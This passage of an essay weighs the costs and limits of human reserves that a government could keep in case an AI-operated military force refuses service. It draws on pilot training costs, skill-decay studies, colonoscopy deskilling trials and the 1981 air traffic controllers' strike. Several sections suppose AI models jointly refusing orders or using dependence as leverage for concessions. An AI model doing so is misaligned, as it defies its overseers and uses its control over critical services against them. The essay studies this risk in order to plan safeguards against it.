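| Aircraft | Cost of training one pilot ($ million) |
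|---|---|
| F-22 fighter | 10.9 |
| F-35A fighter | 10.2 |
| B-52 bomber | 9.7 |
| F-16 fighter | 5.6 |
| C-17 transport | 1.1 |

An Air Force general gave Congress a similar figure, about $11 million for a pilot of the newest fighters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The High Cost of the Pilot Shortage*. Inflation alone would have raised the F-22 figure to about $13.2 million by 2023. At the 2018 price, training 500 F-16 pilots for a reserve would cost $2.8 billion, not counting aircraft or the flying hours that keep pilots in practice.

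According to the aviation blog Alert 5, Mattock and colleagues concluded that the Air Force would do better to pay its existing pilots larger bonuses than to train new ones. A government could likewise pay experienced people to stay in reserve after an AI system took over their jobs. This would work for only one generation, because nobody would gain that experience afterwards.

A government also cannot replace experience quickly. A squadron can turn only a limited number of inexperienced pilots into experienced ones each year, a process modelled by RAND, the research organisation that published the cost estimates. If 20 squadrons could each do this for four pilots a year, they would need more than six years to replace 500 experienced pilots, even if nobody else left. The Mitchell Institute's *Want Combat Airpower?* (2025) reports that the Air Force has been short of about 2,000 pilots for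 more than 20 years, and that fighter pilots account for over half the gap.

Whether a reserve is worth its cost depends partly on what other protection the government has. With a 5% chance of a dispute each year and an equal split, the 40% reserve would reduce concessions by about 24 a year. If the government already had a standby model, the reserve would save only about 3 a year at a 10% chance of joint refusal, and about 12 at a 50% chance. In a crisis, the monthly loss *v* might be ten times larger, which would make all these savings ten times larger too. A reserve is therefore most useful to a government that doubts its standby model or expects demands when war is likely.

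### How quickly people lose a skill

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combines 457 reports on skills with a physical component. People who did not use a skill after training lost half their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. A gunner who had not practised for a year might therefore still fire quickly but miss more often.

If skill continues to fade at the same rate, the whole gain in accuracy disappears in about 13 months and the gain in speed in about 26. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) used nearly the same data and reached a similar result, estimating that people lose all their gains within one to two and a half years of training. A reservist who trained once a year would therefore lose more than 90% of his gain in accuracy before his next session. If he trained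 every three months, he would never lose more than about a quarter.

That calculation assumes that each session fully restores the skill. Tatel cites research on soldiers who operated tank guns and missile launchers, which found that simple refresher exercises often did not fully restore their skills. However, people who have done a job for 20 years probably forget it more slowly than people who have just completed a course.

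Skills that rely on judgement may need more practice than physical ones. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 hours' experience, in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. Most could still read the instruments and steer by hand reasonably well, although only two ever practised without either the autopilot or the system that tells pilots how to steer.

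The pilots did much worse when they had to keep track of their position and decide what to do next. When they navigated by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a significant error, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. The researchers also made the pilots' altimeters show false readings. Five pilots failed to check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude.

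Pilots whose minds wandered more often during the flight made more navigation errors. This suggests that people can keep some of their skill by closely following what the automation does. But Casner and colleagues had no earlier test results for these pilots, so some of them may never have been good at these tasks. Physical skills may decline too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots and concluded that automation erodes their fine control of the aircraft.

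Officers supervising an AI-operated force would have to take over the kind of work Casner's pilots found hardest, such as noticing a false report or working out where their units were. They might regain the ability to steer a vehicle much sooner than these skills.

### Doctors who work with AI

The most direct evidence on AI and skill loss comes from colonoscopies. During the exam, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors did worse without AI after they had started using it.

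In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, which can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, but the researchers did not randomly assign patients to examinations without AI. Those patients may have differed after AI was introduced, or the season may have affected the results.

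A Norwegian trial found no such decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
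|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. After they stopped, they did no better or worse than at the start, once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients.

The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. If they are right, officers could recover some of their ability after an AI system stopped working, though an enemy might attack before they had recovered it.

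The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall to about 23%, a rise to about 31%, or anything in between. Three of the less experienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

AI may even help beginners learn. In a study of six doctors, those who had trained with AI later got better results when working independently (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*). But the doctors in all these studies still did most of the examination themselves. People in an AI-operated force might do none of the work for years and would probably lose far more skill.

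A government could reduce this risk by giving the reserve separate staff who do real work without AI every day. If it relied instead on the officers who supervise the AI, their skills might fade, as the Polish doctors' skills seemed to.

### The controllers' strike of 1981

On 3 August 1981, most American air traffic controllers went on strike for higher pay, a shorter working week and better pensions, although federal law forbade them to strike. Their previous contract had expired, so the strike was partly an ordinary wage dispute, but they were also using the country's dependence on them to demand more than the government had offered. President Reagan ordered them back to work and, on 5 August, dismissed those who refused.

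About 11,400 of the 17,272 controllers walked out, according to *Air Traffic Control System*, a special investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Time's *Turbulence in the Tower* reported that about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 other controllers and 500 military controllers kept the system running. Delta and Eastern flew about two-thirds of their scheduled departures on the first full day, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Airlines weather strike 'shockingly well'*. The NTSB found that the system could handle 75% to 83% of the airlines' pre-strike schedules.

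The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the system, had planned for a strike more than a year in advance. Time's *The Skies Grow Friendlier* describes how the FAA cut flights most at busy hours. At Chicago's O'Hare airport, for example, airlines had to cancel 60% of flights between 7 p.m. and 8 p.m. They could choose which flights to cancel, and usually chose the least profitable. Essential military flights kept priority, and night-time freight was hardly affected. The country therefore lost less than the number of cancelled flights suggests.

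Restoring the staff took much longer than restoring the flights. The numbers of fully qualified controllers for 1985 and earlier come from *Conditions Within the Air Traffic Control Work Force at Six FAA Facilities*, testimony by Herbert McLure (1986) of GAO, and the last figure comes from GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991).

| Date | Fully qualified controllers | Share of pre-strike number |
|---|---|---|
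| July 1981 | 13,200 | 100% |
| After the strike | 3,400 | 26% |
| September 1985 | 8,300 | 63% |
| September 1990 | 10,800 | 82% |

The FAA lifted its last special limits on flights in December 1983, about 28 months after the strike began. If it had relaxed them at a steady rate, the total loss would have equalled about three months of normal traffic. Replacing the fully qualified staff took longer than restoring service and was still incomplete after nine years, even though the FAA believed it had employed more controllers than it needed before the strike. GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991) put the total workforce only 4% below the agency's goal ten years after the strike, but some of the busiest facilities had much larger shortages.

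Before the strike, a new controller needed four to five years to qualify fully. The government halved this by waiving rules on how long trainees had to spend in each grade. But *FAA Air Traffic Controller Staffing Issues* (McLure, 1986) reported that about 60% of the trainees hired for the centres that handle flights between airports failed or left. A centre that needed 100 controllers therefore had to hire about 250 people. At their early 1986 rate of progress, these centres would have needed about nine more years to reach their staffing standard.

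The replacement system may have been less safe. The NTSB concluded soon after the strike that a high level of safety was possible while the FAA rebuilt its workforce. In 1986, however, GAO's consultant, the Flight Safety Foundation, judged that the system was less safe than before. Controllers at the New York centre had worked more than 60,000 hours of overtime in the 1984 financial year. A reserve can seem to cope for years while its members become exhausted.

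The reserve let the government refuse the union's demands, but it did not prevent the strike. The strikers had expected to ground far more flights than they did. A provider that underestimates a reserve may make a demand the government will reject, and the breakdown then harms both sides. A government could avoid this by testing its reserve openly, though an enemy would also learn from the test. In 1981 the FAA itself may not have known how good its reserve was. GAO found that supervisors had to keep up their skill at controlling traffic, but that the FAA had no specific method of checking that they did.

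An AI-operated force would be harder to replace in this way. The supervisors had once done the strikers' job, and about a third of the controllers stayed at work. Copies of one AI model would be much less likely to divide into strikers and non-strikers, and after a generation, their human supervisors might never have done the work. The FAA could also reduce the workload by telling airlines to fly less, but a government has no such control over an enemy's attacks.

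### Speed and equipment

A human reserve might be useless for missile defence against an enemy whose AI could choose targets and attack within seconds, but this is much less of a problem for guarding bases, repairing roads or laying mines. Suppose 70% of the expected loss came from fast attacks and 30% from slower threats, and people could prevent 10% of the loss from fast attacks and 80% of the loss from slower threats. The reserve would prevent 31% of the total loss, and *M* would be 1,856. If people could do nothing about fast attacks, *M* would rise to 2,024, still well below 2,600.

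The reserve could also use automation that did not depend on the provider. Since 1980, US warships have carried the Phalanx gun, which can detect and shoot at an incoming missile without a person choosing the target. Simple systems like this would probably miss some attacks that a modern AI could stop, but they would not refuse an order because of something learned in training. A country with nuclear weapons could keep people in charge of retaliation, and the threat of retaliation might deter a large attack even if the country's other defences were weak. This would lower *v* in the formula.

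These estimates are guesses. The reserve's ability to hold out for two years would not matter if a war between AI-operated forces were decided in the first few hours.

Human reserves also need equipment they can operate. A reserve pilot cannot fly a drone that has no manual controls, and a planner who gets all his reports through the provider's software may not know where his own troops are. The government would have to require manual controls and separate communications when it bought the equipment, or keep older machines in working order. Keeping older machines may save less money than expected, because aircraft need spare parts and skilled mechanics, as the Afghan government found in 2021.

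### Keeping a reserve through quiet years

A reserve that deters demands will seem to have done nothing. When money is short, a minister can cut its training without any immediate harm. If the cut reduced the share of the service the reserve could supply from 40% to 10%, *M* would rise from 1,640 to 2,360, but the minister would see only a saving in the accounts. A provider that worked alongside the reserve might notice the decline before the minister did.

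Even services in daily use have this problem. GAO's *FAA Air Traffic Controller Staffing and Related Issues* (1987) reported that the number of trainee controllers fluctuated with the budget despite a well-known shortage. RAND's *Retaining U.S. Air Force Pilots* notes that airlines can draw pilots away and that the Air Force must defend its request for retention pay because that spending is discretionary. RAND (2015) found shortages of fighter pilots in both the Air Force's reserve and full-time units.

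Congress could set a minimum size for the reserve by law, as it did for air traffic controllers after the strike. The FAA had met the required total of 15,000 by 1987, but McLure had pointed out in 1986 that the agency's count included clerical assistants who did not control traffic and were not trained to. A better law would set a minimum for what the reserve must be able to do. For example, the law could require the reserve to run air defence for a week each year without the provider's AI, while independent inspectors recorded how many practice attacks it stopped.

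### When the reserve becomes the provider

Many of the people the FAA hired to replace the strikers later formed a new union, according to UTA Libraries' *The 1981 PATCO Strike*. GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1986) reported that the controllers then at work opposed rehiring the dismissed strikers. The head of the FAA cited their opposition, and the harm to their morale, as reasons not to rehire. The government could still have rehired the strikers, but doing so would have risked trouble with the controllers it now depended on.

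A military reserve could gain similar leverage, as Israel's reserve pilots did in 2023. It would have little leverage while the main force was working, because the government could do without it, and the most when the main force refused to serve. In the earlier example, the reserve reduces *M* by 960, so its members could ask for up to that much to take over. If they got half of that, *M* would be 2,120 instead of 1,640. The original provider could foresee this and demand more from the start.

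The government could agree on emergency pay in advance, divide the reserve into units that can work independently, and choose people who would be unlikely to join a refusal. When US air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, their replacements included supervisors, who were not on strike, and military controllers, who were under orders. If all the replacements had come from the strikers' union, they might have sympathised with their former colleagues and walked out too.
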